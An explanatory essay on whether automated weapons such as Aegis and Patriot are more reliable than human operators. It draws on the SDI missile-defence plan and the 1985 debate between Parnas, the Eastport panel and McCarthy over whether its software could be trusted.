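# Are computer-controlled weapons more reliable than people? The Strategic Defense Initiative and the record of automated-weapon failures

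## What does it mean to say that a weapon is more reliable than a person?

In a computer-controlled weapon, a program does some or all of the work of finding a target, identifying it and deciding whether to fire. Armed forces developed such weapons early for air defence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the American effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic attack from the air (CNAS, 2021). From the late 1950s, a network called SAGE combined reports from many radars into tracks, the computer's running records of individual objects, and operators then ordered the defences to engage. Later systems took over more of the sequence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, names four that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person firing each shot: the Phalanx ship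 gun, the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American plan of the 1980s for a missile shield partly in space, would have left many firing decisions to computers because people seemed too slow.

A ship's crew can have only seconds to stop a missile. On 30 January 2024, in the Red Sea, the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about one mile away. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which leaves a little over five seconds for the last mile. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) pointed out that the official account did not establish whether the missile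 was heading for the ship, or why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it earlier.

Many people conclude from cases like this that a computer, which does not tire, panic or hesitate, will decide better than a person under pressure. Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, comes close to that view in *Trust in the Machine*, where she argues that American policy overrates human judgment. She opens with a fictional destroyer that sinks because its settings required a person's approval and the crew had less than five seconds to give it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, is more wary. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes two common intuitions, trust in the machine's precision and fear of a machine that nobody can stop, and he thinks both have a basis in fact.

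### Speed, consistency and correctness

The belief that a weapon is more reliable than a person combines the claims that it is faster, more consistent, and more often right. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Speed is the easiest to establish. According to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, the Aegis radar can follow more than 100 targets while it searches the sky and guides missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, grew less optimistic about automation over more than 35 years of work on Patriot. Yet in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly, and that a mass attack could overwhelm a crew.

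Consistency means that the same input produces the same output, whether at the start or the end of a night watch. Conventional software is consistent almost by definition, because it does exactly what its programmers told it to do. Scharre observes that this makes it reliable or maddening, depending on whether the instructions suit the situation.

Speed and consistency do not guarantee correctness, which here means that an object the program labels a missile really is one. A consistent program that is wrong once will be wrong again whenever the same circumstances recur. Scharre cites a retired Air Force general's television account of the first Pacific deployment of the F-22, an American fighter. According to that account, eight of the aircraft crossed the international date line and the onboard computer systems of all eight shut down. This was a shared fault, a single defect that makes many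 copies of a system fail together, so spare copies do not help.

Scharre bases his main warning on this property. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, because people err in different ways, but a fleet of identical weapons might. A weapon that errs less often than a person could therefore still do more harm when it does err. Scharre perhaps draws the contrast too sharply, since uniform training can give people shared faults too. Hawley found that the Army had trained Patriot crews largely through rote drills, and he judged the crews' performance brittle in the same sense as the software, because neither coped well with situations that had not been planned for.

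### Reliability and the two kinds of error

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is required to do, under stated conditions, for a stated time. The conditions matter because, as Montgomery notes, a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can make a ship's radar register contacts that do not exist or miss real ones. The error rate of the Aegis radar is secret, but a rate measured on the open ocean would not hold close to shore.

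One number may be enough to describe the reliability of a weapon that only has to fire when someone pulls the trigger. A weapon that also picks its target can fail in two ways. A false engagement is firing at something it should not. A missed engagement is failing to fire at a real threat, or failing to hit it. Friendly fire, which military reports call fratricide, is a false engagement against one's own or allied forces. The Pentagon's 2012 directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, which leaves out missed engagements.

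The two errors are linked through the firing threshold, the amount of evidence that the program needs before it treats an object as a target. Suppose a system gives every track a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles an enemy missile, and fires above a set score. With invented figures for 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, the results might look like this:

| Score needed to fire | Missed engagements (of 100 missiles) | False engagements (of 100 friendly aircraft) |
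|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 30 |

Lowering the threshold for firing protects the ship from more missiles, but it also leads the ship to shoot down more friendly aircraft. Only better evidence, such as a sharper radar or a working identification signal, can reduce both errors at once. Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* mentions a filter that crews can apply to keep slow-flying seabirds from swamping the computer. The filter is a small example of this trade-off, because if someone set its speed cutoff too high, it could also discard a slow drone.

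Where the threshold ought to lie depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability, given the sensor data, that an object is a real threat. Holding fire then carries an expected loss of *p* times the cost of a missed engagement, and firing carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false one. If one leaves aside the chance that the shot misses, firing is the smaller loss when

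*p* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed)).

If commanders regard a missed missile as nine times as bad as the loss of a friendly aircraft, the formula gives a threshold of 0.1, so the weapon should fire even when the odds are almost nine to one that the object is harmless. Somebody has to choose that ratio, however fast the computer is, and a weapon set up for one war may have the wrong ratio for the next.

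### Who approves the shot

With Aegis, the same equipment can leave more or less of the decision to people. Montgomery says that before a deployment, the crew gathers the characteristics of likely threats in the region and writes if-then rules called "doctrine statements". When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its position, course and speed, whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water, and its identification friend or foe (IFF) response, the coded radio signal an aircraft sends when asked which side it is on. If the result matches a hostile pattern, the system calculates how to hit the object and selects a weapon. It can then launch the weapon without human intervention.

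When the crew lets that sequence run and watches it from consoles, a human is on the loop, meaning that the weapon fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. The US Navy normally keeps a human in the loop instead, so Aegis fires only after a person approves the particular engagement. It does this by adding a deliberate break before the launch, partly in the rules themselves and partly through a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. Operators whom Montgomery interviewed said they followed this practice because they saw lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility and because they did not trust the system enough to let it run, in part because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact.

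A fully autonomous weapon would carry out the same sequence with nobody able to observe it and intervene in time. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an existing weapon that can search a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours and that its operators may be unable to recall. Whether a weapon is supervised or fully autonomous depends on how much time people have to intervene as well as on its design. Scharre compares some supervisors to an inattentive passenger who could in theory grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic. A ship's crew with five seconds to intervene may be in much the same position, even without automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking other evidence.

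Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* observes that there is no generally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It expressly includes weapons that a person can override, so Aegis with a human on the loop qualifies. Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College Press, objects to the emphasis on what an operator can do after activation, and wants policy to define human judgment across the entire engagement process. Aegis is some evidence for his view, since its crew exercises much of its judgment when it writes the rules, possibly long before any missile appears.

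### Parts, programs and requirements

Hardware fails because parts wear out or break. Engineers can measure how often this happens and use spares to reduce the risk. If each of two radars is broken one day in a hundred, and their breakdowns are independent, both will be broken on the same day only once in ten thousand days.

Software fails because of design errors present from the start, not because it wears out. An error stays hidden until some input triggers it, as crossing the International Date Line did in the F-22. A backup computer running the same program would have shut down as well. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at those lower rates, it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though we can't tell from the count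 alone how many of them matter.

A wrong specification is harder to detect, because the program does what its designers mistakenly asked for. An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the logic of the system's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Safeguard's job was to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley considers near-complete automation reasonable for that job, because tolerance for risk is very high in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in a cluttered sky where real threats may be rare among many friendly aircraft, so the borrowed logic could run exactly as written and still be unsuitable.

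If "what it is required to do" in the definition of reliability means the written requirement, a weapon can pass every test and still kill the wrong people. Scharre avoids this problem by defining the probability of failure against the operator's intentions in a particular environment. This is a better standard for a weapon, but it is much harder to test against because nobody can write down in advance everything an operator would not want.

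### What a fair comparison needs

To claim that a machine is more reliable than a person, one has to compare them on the same task, but militaries often give them different ones. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army now has Patriot crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. Comparing their records would therefore reveal little about which is more reliable, because the targets are different.

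The conditions have to match too. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, treats a ship defending itself at sea as a relatively low-risk use of autonomy, because there is little nearby to hit by mistake. A good record there does not carry over to a crowded sky above a land battle. Success in rehearsed trials does not carry over to combat either. Hawley reports that mistakes like those Patriot made in the 2003 invasion of Iraq recurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

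A measure of reliability has to count both false engagements and missed ones. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in that invasion, the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in the campaign, so they made no more false engagements. Hawley adds that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. If they had, the order might have led to missed engagements, and a count of friendly fire alone would have shown only the improvement.

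Finally, a fair comparison must count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion were friendly fire, a rate of 18 percent that Army investigators called unacceptable. That rate indicates how far to trust a shot once the weapon has fired. But the danger to a pilot each time a battery observed the aircraft was something like one in a million. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 batteries watched the sky, and a Pentagon task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

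For people the matching count is harder to obtain, since a lookout who correctly ignores a friendly aircraft seldom leaves a record. Self-driving cars are easier to assess. Transformer points out that Waymo gathered data over millions of miles of driving, and that no similar data exist for autonomous weapons. Eleven engagements are too few to replace such data. If they are treated as independent trials, two errors in 11 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon errs in fewer than one engagement in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive engagements without an error.

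## Why did the planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative want computers to make the decisions?

The planners of SDI argued that computers should make the decisions because a defence against ballistic missiles would have to act faster than people could. They had no past engagements to cite as evidence, because nobody had ever fought off a nuclear missile attack.

### What Reagan asked for

In a televised speech on the defence budget on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Until then the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate against any nuclear attack. A 1972 treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 launchers each for missiles that shoot down other missiles. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space*, a critical history of the programme, report that Reagan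 soon spoke of "assured survival" in place of "assured destruction". He also made clear that he wanted to protect people, not just missile launchers.

That aim set a very high standard for the defence. If a shield over missile silos lets some warheads through, enough silos may survive to retaliate. A shield over cities can let far fewer through, since a single warhead can kill a large part of a city's population.

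The promise came before the technical study. White House staff drafted the passage in secret, and according to SpaceNews, its principal drafter, Robert McFarlane, showed the speech to the president's science adviser on 19 March, four days before the broadcast. Lakoff and York write that no specialists in defence technology or strategy reviewed the decision beforehand. The day after the speech, Senator Edward Kennedy attacked what he called "reckless Star Wars schemes". History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars* recounts that some of Reagan's own supporters took up the nickname.

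Reagan then ordered a study of whether such a missile defense could be built. More than 50 scientists and engineers took part under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) summarizes their work for the public and includes the planners' early reasoning about computers.

### A defence in layers

Fletcher's team planned for attacks ranging from fewer than 100 missiles to a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000, carrying over 30,000 warheads. They proposed to attack the missiles at every stage of flight.

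In the boost phase, while the engines burn, a missile is hot, bright and fragile, and all its warheads are still in one place. This phase lasts several minutes, according to *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme on computing. After the engines stop, a small carrier vehicle called a bus releases the warheads one by one, along with any decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. No air slows the light decoys, so they follow the same kind of path as the heavy warheads and are hard to tell apart from them. The atmosphere separates them in the terminal phase, but that phase may last as little as 40 seconds. A missile fired from a submarine may have almost no midcourse phase.

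The boost phase mattered most to the planners because destroying a missile then could leave the later layers of the defense with at least 100 fewer objects to handle. Fletcher's team expected that a future missile could release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys. Even at 100 decoys per missile, 3,000 missiles would put 300,000 decoys into space along with the warheads.

No layer had to be perfect. If each of three layers let through 10 percent of the warheads that reached it, then out of 30,000 warheads, 3,000 would get past the first layer, 300 past the second and 30 past the third, or 0.1 percent of the total. Fletcher's team thought that three such layers would probably cost less than a single layer that was 99.9 percent effective.

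### The time available for a decision

To destroy a missile in its boost phase, the defence must complete several steps before the missile's engines stop. Satellites must detect the flame, and the system must then confirm that the signal is a real launch and work out where the missile is heading. A person or a computer must decide to engage it. The system must then assign a weapon within range and fire it, and the weapon must reach the missile.

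The time left for the decision is the length of the boost phase minus the time taken by the other steps. The table shows this for a weapon 1,000 kilometres from its target, assuming that detection and confirmation take 30 seconds in all and that assigning the weapon takes no time. The projectile travels at 5 kilometres a second, the lowest speed for a "hypervelocity" gun in the summary's glossary.

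| Engines burn for | Weapon | Detect and confirm | Travel | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Projectile | 30 seconds | 200 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 5 minutes | Laser | 30 seconds | almost none | about 270 seconds |
| 1 minute | Projectile | 30 seconds | 200 seconds | none (170 seconds too late) |
| 1 minute | Laser | 30 seconds | almost none | about 30 seconds |

The one-minute cases come from a countermeasure that the planners took seriously, the "fast-burn" booster. *SDI* (1985), a progress report from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, says that such boosters could cut off after about a minute at low altitude. A shorter burn would mean a smaller payload, as the Eastport panel pointed out, but could still take away most of the defender's time. The office hoped to respond with much faster projectiles, which would reach their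 targets sooner but still leave less than a minute for everything else.

The laser figures overstate the time available for a decision. Some of the lasers under study would have had to hold the beam on a missile until it burned through, then turn to the next, so every second of deliberation would have reduced the number of missiles each laser could destroy.

A president who was awake, informed and in contact might be able to give a single order to open fire within 270 seconds, but that is far too little time for anyone to approve each shot. Engaging 3,000 missiles in 270 seconds would require about 11 decisions a second. The midcourse phase allows more time, but there are far more objects to sort. If the boost-phase layer failed completely, the defense would have to sort 30,000 warheads and 300,000 decoys in 25 minutes, or 220 objects a second.

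Even if the president gave the order to open fire, a human would at best have been "on the loop", watching a battle that moved too fast for anyone to judge each shot.

Assigning weapons to targets also required a large calculation. The Eastport panel assumed that a weapon in orbit could reach about 2,000 kilometres, so each platform covered about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles came from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, only about 10 percent of the orbiting weapons could fire at them during the boost phase. The weapons in range would change continually as the platforms moved, and some platforms might already have been destroyed.

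Few people disputed that an interceptor had to steer itself once it was on its way. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of June 1984, an interceptor guided by its own sensor collided with a target outside the atmosphere. The two closed at more than 20,000 miles an hour, or about 9 kilometres a second, so the gap between them would have shrunk by more than 2 kilometres in the quarter of a second a person takes to react. But a machine's ability to steer toward a chosen target does not show that it can choose the target correctly.

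### What the Fletcher study left to people

Fletcher's team gave computers most of the work of the battle. This work, called battle management, would consist of tracking targets, assigning weapons to them and checking the results. Computers would filter the sensor data and keep a file on every object they could not readily classify as harmless. They would then allocate sensors and weapons to maximise some quantity, such as the number of targets destroyed, and recalculate whenever the situation changed significantly.

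The team called each layer of this system "semiautonomous", with its own computers, sensors, weapons and rules of engagement. The word probably refers to each layer's independence from the other layers, since it appears in a description of what each layer would have of its own. We can't tell from it how independent the computers would be of people.

The plan described people's role only in outline. The team wrote that a commander would have different options in each phase because events moved at different speeds. The system would also send information to outside authorities, who would judge whether hostilities were developing, set the level of alert and take action on the release of weapons. In the published summary, the team did not explain how long the authorities would have to respond or what the system would do if they didn't, and did not describe a person approving individual shots.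 As with Aegis, people would have exercised much of their judgment beforehand, by writing rules.

Fletcher's team was more definite about which errors it preferred. Midcourse sensors had to recognise most of the warheads, even if this meant many false alarms, and the system had to track every credible object from release to destruction. This amounts to a low firing threshold, which makes sense when failing to fire at a warhead may mean losing a city and firing at a false target may waste one interceptor. The defence could still run out of interceptors, and attackers use decoys to make this happen. The team therefore wanted interceptors cheap enough to use on objects that the sensors could not identify.

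This reasoning is much weaker for the boost phase. A false engagement then might shoot down a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, possibly in the middle of a crisis, and the other side could take it for the start of a war. The planners had strong reasons to fire early, but a mistake in this phase could do the most harm, and people had the least time to catch it.

The Eastport panel took a middle position in 1985. It thought that strategic forces needed human intervention, but that a purely defensive force might not need as much control as an offensive one. It also noted that warning from SDI's sensors did not have to trigger an automatic response and could even give people more time to decide. People would gain that time only if the sensors were used for warning and not connected directly to the weapons. Intercepting missiles in their boost phase would use up the extra time.

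### What supporters claimed for the computers

Fletcher's team wrote that the computing of the 1960s could not have managed a layered defence, but that after later advances the necessary facilities would "in all likelihood" become available. They did not claim that the computers would be flawless, and they expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware. The software would have about 10 million lines and would have to work "reliably, safely, and predictably". They also wanted computing that needed no maintenance for ten years and lost performance gradually when parts failed. They listed tools for writing battle management software among the problems that would probably take ten to twenty years of research.

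These are requirements, with a forecast that engineers could probably meet them. The 1985 progress report was similar in tone. Its examples included a signal processor that recovered after one of its units failed, and a network of small computers that could keep working when some of them broke down. Both address worn or damaged parts but don't protect against a shared fault in the program. For the software itself, the office had begun a research project that aimed to use artificial intelligence to produce "trusted complex software" quickly.

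Officials came much closer to promising perfection when they described the whole shield. In the covering letter to the Fletcher summary, the Pentagon's research office described the president's goal as "eliminating the threat" of ballistic missiles and said that new technologies held great promise for achieving it, despite the uncertainties. The team used the figure of 99.9 percent only to illustrate how layers combine, but it gives an idea of the performance they had in mind.

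A promise about the shield implies one about its computers. The multiplication that reduces 30,000 warheads to 30 works only if the layers fail independently, and battle management would have linked them all, handing data from one phase to the next. Let *q* be the probability that a shared fault disables all three layers on the day of the attack. The expected share of warheads that get through is then

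*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.001.

If *q* is one in a hundred, the expected share of warheads that get through is about 1.1 percent, or 330 warheads instead of 30. This is an average of two very different outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100, about 30 warheads would arrive, and in the remaining case all 30,000 would. To keep the expected share below 0.2 percent, the chance of such a failure could be no more than about one in a thousand, and nobody could test the system in a real attack. Fletcher's team did not state such a requirement in the summary, though the president's aim of protecting people depended on something like it.

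By December 1985 the Eastport panel was using a lower standard than "assured survival". It did not expect early deployments to be "near-perfect", but valued them for making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Even a system built between 2000 and 2010 was meant to deny those planners reasonable assurance of success. A shield can do that and still let many warheads through, so this standard is much easier for the computers to meet.

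Critics sometimes overstated what supporters had claimed. A contributor to The New York Review of Books called Reagan's objective an "infallible" defence, a word that does not appear in the passages quoted from the speech. *Reagan views 'star wars' space plan*, an October 1983 item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that critics asked whether a "foolproof" system was possible. Both words are understandable readings of "impotent and obsolete", but they do not accurately describe what Fletcher's team claimed for the computers.

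Science Musings' *Star Wars*, a newspaper column from June 1986, predicted that computers would control every aspect of the system, including deciding whether a missile was hostile and whether to fire. This was a fair inference from the timing for individual shots, but it left out the outside authorities that Fletcher's team had given some part in releasing weapons.

Much of the public quarrel was about other things. *Time*'s *A panel shoots down Star Wars* reported in 1984 on a study by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The group's chairman, the physicist Henry Kendall, said that scientists knew how to defeat such defences but not how to build them. Daniel Graham, a retired general who supported the programme, dismissed the study as the work of "those Charles River boys who say it can't be done." As *Time* quoted him, he gave no argument about whether the system would work.

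The supporters' strongest argument for automation was therefore that a boost-phase defence would be impossible without it. They were largely right about the timing, and some opponents agreed. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* also reasoned that the speed of the weapons would make computers central, but treated this as a danger. That speed meant people could not have approved each shot, but it was no evidence that a computer would have chosen correctly. The software engineer David Parnas pressed this second point in 1985. Someone could accept all the planners' timings and still oppose building the system.

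## Could the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative have been trusted?

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the Strategic Defense Initiative's software. He had resigned from the programme's Eastport panel on 28 June 1985, submitting the paper's eight essays with his resignation. He had consulted on defence projects for years, including more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He wrote that his objections were technical, not political.

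### Parnas's argument

Parnas began with a difference between software and the products of older kinds of engineering. A bridge behaves continuously, so a slightly heavier truck bends it only slightly more. If it holds 20 tons and 40 tons, it will hold 30. The same inference fails for software because a program branches on conditions, and a tiny change in the input can make it execute a sequence of instructions that nobody has run before. A missile-defence program that correctly handles 600 or 700 missiles might still fail with 650.

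Engineers could avoid this problem if they could test every case, as they did with early digital devices that had few possible states. Large programs have far too many states for that. A program with only 50 yes-or-no variables has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible states, and checking a million of them every second would take 36 years. Each further variable doubles the time. Computer hardware also has many states, but engineers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively, whereas software seldom has such repetition.

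Banking software has the same problems, yet people rely on it. Parnas's explanation was that programming is a trial-and-error craft. Companies release a program once they find new errors rarely enough to satisfy managers, and users discover many of the rest. He thought a missile shield could not go through this process.

One obstacle was that nobody would know the targets' characteristics before the battle. Programmers who write fire-control software rely on assumptions about the enemy's weapons to decide how the program recognises a target, how often it samples the sensors and what it filters out as noise. The Soviet Union could secretly change its warheads and decoys. It could also destroy some of the system's computers and jam the links between the others, so the programmers would not know what equipment their program would run on. Engineers usually make sure that a program meets its deadlines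 by planning for the heaviest load, but the programmers could not do this because the attacker would decide how heavy the load was.

The planners hoped the system would lose performance gradually as parts failed. Parnas had seen this work only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

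The shield's software also could not have been tested realistically, because nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to find its errors. Programmers test even small changes to a military aircraft's software extensively, first on the ground and then in flight under conditions close to battle, yet errors still turn up in combat. Some errors appear only in unusual circumstances, such as the clock error in a Patriot battery in 1991, which grew the longer the system ran.

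Finally, a missile attack would be over in about half an hour, leaving no time to repair the software. Parnas thought that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. He recalled that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

The size of the program made all of this worse. Adams reports in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, that some analyses raised the early estimate of 10 million lines of code to more than 40 million. But Parnas's argument did not depend on size, since even a much smaller program would have faced unknown targets without ever having been tested realistically.

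### Why he expected no rescue from new methods

Parnas had spent much of his career working on better ways to write software. In 1977 he began rebuilding a Navy program with the methods that academics recommended, such as complete written requirements and small modules that hide their inner workings from each other. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still going in 1985. He concluded that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. He also concluded that they worked best for people who had already built a similar system, which nobody had done in the case of the shield.

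Parnas expected even less from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s the term often meant rule-based programs, for which programmers asked human experts how they solved a problem and turned the answers into rules. Parnas found that such rules tended to be inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers then added a new rule for each case the old ones missed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. The method also needed experts to copy, and Parnas asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. His objection to handwritten rules does not automatically apply to programs that learn from data.

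Parnas doubted that mathematical proof could establish the software's reliability, even though a proof covers every possible input at once. The proved programs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long, while the shield's software would be at least 20,000 times that size. His deeper objection was that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for unknown decoys. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he considered its assumptions extremely unrealistic.

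### A claim about confidence

Parnas summed up his argument by writing that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." He meant that nobody would have sufficient reason to expect the software to work, which could have been true even if it had then worked perfectly in an attack.

In places he went further, writing that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect another 20 years of research to change this. His premises support the narrower claim much better. Nobody could establish that the program was correct because the targets were unknown and tests were missing, but this does not mean the program was wrong.

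How reliable the software had to be depended on what the shield was for. A government that meant to give up its own missiles and rely on the shield would need to know that the software worked, but one that only wanted to make an attacker hesitate could accept much less certainty. Adams traces part of the dispute to this difference. Parnas took Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" literally, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport panel, thought that any progress towards a missile defence would be a major accomplishment.

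### The Eastport panel's reply

The Eastport Study Group reported in December 1985, after Parnas had left the panel, and accepted much of his argument. It agreed that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system except in a war, and that no new programming technique would save the project. It also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen were probably unbuildable. The contractors had concentrated on sensors and weapons and treated the software as something to add later, for less than five percent of the cost.

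The panel nevertheless concluded that trustworthy software was possible if the designers chose a system that needed simpler software. Most discussion had assumed a tightly coordinated shield, in which every weapon would act on a shared picture of the whole battle. The panel compared its preferred design to an army, whose commander does not direct each soldier. Satellites near each other would form "battle groups", and each group would track and attack the missiles within its reach. The groups would send summaries to a central command, which would keep the authority to release weapons and could arm some groups and not others.

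Loose coordination wastes ammunition, because two platforms may shoot at the same missile while another gets through. From a preliminary analysis and simulations, the panel estimated that platforms choosing their boost-phase targets independently, using only their own sensors, would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence. The panel thought looser coordination was worth the extra shots, since more interceptors could be bought but no amount of money would produce a working program of unlimited complexity.

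This design also offered an answer to Parnas's objection about testing. If battle groups did not depend on each other, engineers could test one group at a time and infer how the whole shield would perform. The panel pointed out that the United States already reasoned this way about its nuclear missiles, which it had never fired all at once. If 16 of 20 test missiles reach their targets, planners expect about 80 percent to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. With only 20 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 56 to 94 percent, but planners could narrow it by running more tests.

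The panel also proposed that several teams build separate simulators and check them against each other. Engineers would test the real computers by feeding simulated attacks to satellites already in orbit. Programs would check their own results as they ran and include estimates of uncertainty with their numbers. For example, a count of 600 missile launches give or take 4 might justify activating the defence, while 600 give or take 400 would suggest that something was wrong with the sensors.

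Even so, the panel could not remove all coordination. In the midcourse phase, the shield had to identify which regions faced the heaviest concentrations of warheads and attack those warheads first. The panel thought this could substantially reduce the number that got through, but admitted that engineers could not easily test it directly. They would have to rely on simulation instead.

An earlier military network shows how a system can work at one size and fail at a larger one. Adams describes an exercise with the Pentagon's worldwide command network, which transmitted messages satisfactorily in routine operation but performed far worse when more regional centres joined. The panel could fairly answer that this supported its own design, which would avoid such dependence.

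### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disputed the argument on different grounds. In his *Statement on SDI*, which survives among his computer files from August 1985, he denied that any principle of computer science limits the reliability of software. No theorem rules out 10 million correct lines of code, or 100 million. He suspected that colleagues were exaggerating what their expertise could show because they opposed the programme.

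McCarthy gave the example of the software that ran AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges, which he said was close to 50 million lines long. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts from July, he had made the stronger claim that this program worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The drafts gave its length as about 10 million instructions, so his figures are rough, but either would make it comparable in size to the program that the planners expected to need.

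He also proposed ways to check the software without a real battle. Engineers could build simulated environments harsher than anything they expected to meet, and could prove parts of the program correct, with computers checking the proofs. Many existing programs contained sections for emergencies too dangerous to stage. He thought it premature to call the software impossible, since nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons. The shield also did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

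In December he added an argument about money in a second *Statement on SDI* (1985). He wrote that space programmes had suffered far more failures from hardware than from software, so a project that needed better software could afford to spend more on it. He acknowledged that this was an impression from reading newspapers, and he listed the questions a proper survey would have to answer.

McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled out the software, but Parnas had not claimed one about the number of lines, and his argument does not need one. McCarthy's point about undecided requirements is also weaker than it looks, because the programme could eventually settle on its own sensors and weapons, but the enemy would still choose the decoys.

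The telephone example shows that a huge program can work the first time it runs as a whole, but the telephone system had no opponent. AT&T's engineers knew what a telephone call looked like, and their customers were not designing calls to deceive the exchange. The engineers could also observe millions of ordinary calls and correct whatever went wrong.

### The debate at MIT

The two sides met in a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sponsored by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of military computing. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, built a university teaching module around the recording. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers could not meet the requirements. Cohen and Charles Seitz, another member of the Eastport panel, argued that they could. Some of the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos,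 mentioned that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, because keeping many scattered computers in exact agreement during a battle is so hard. The Eastport panel had rejected that requirement.

Seitz argued that engineers understood hierarchies well and that a hierarchy divides naturally into modules, which are easier to build and test. Cohen offered the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that people trusted with lives. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, whereas the president could not ask Moscow to delay a war. In his essays, he described a shuttle flight that was delayed because events inside its computers occurred in an unlucky order. The Eastport panel drew the opposite lesson from the shuttle programme, arguing that although errors had delayed launches, none had ever appeared in the critical software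 for ascent and descent.

Bowyer also compared the shield with other complex systems, including telephone switching, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. He listed six properties that make software hard to design and test, such as real-time deadlines, uncontrolled conditions for the sensors and an intelligent adversary, and only the shield had all six.

He judged Parnas's technical argument essentially correct and thought that Seitz had not refuted it. He summarized their exchange, in terms he called oversimplified, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz answering "We can build it." The panel's written report did propose testing the shield by testing its parts, though the summary may be fair to what Seitz said that night. Whether the proposal answers Parnas's objection depends on how many tests are enough and whether the parts would fail independently.

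### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose that a shield has some probability *p* of failing in an attack, and that engineers could stage realistic attacks that were independent of each other. The chance that the shield survives *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 1 percent, it would survive 100 attacks in a row about 37 percent of the time, so a perfect record over 100 trials would prove rather little. To show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 percent, the engineers need

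0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299, or about 300 trials without a single failure.

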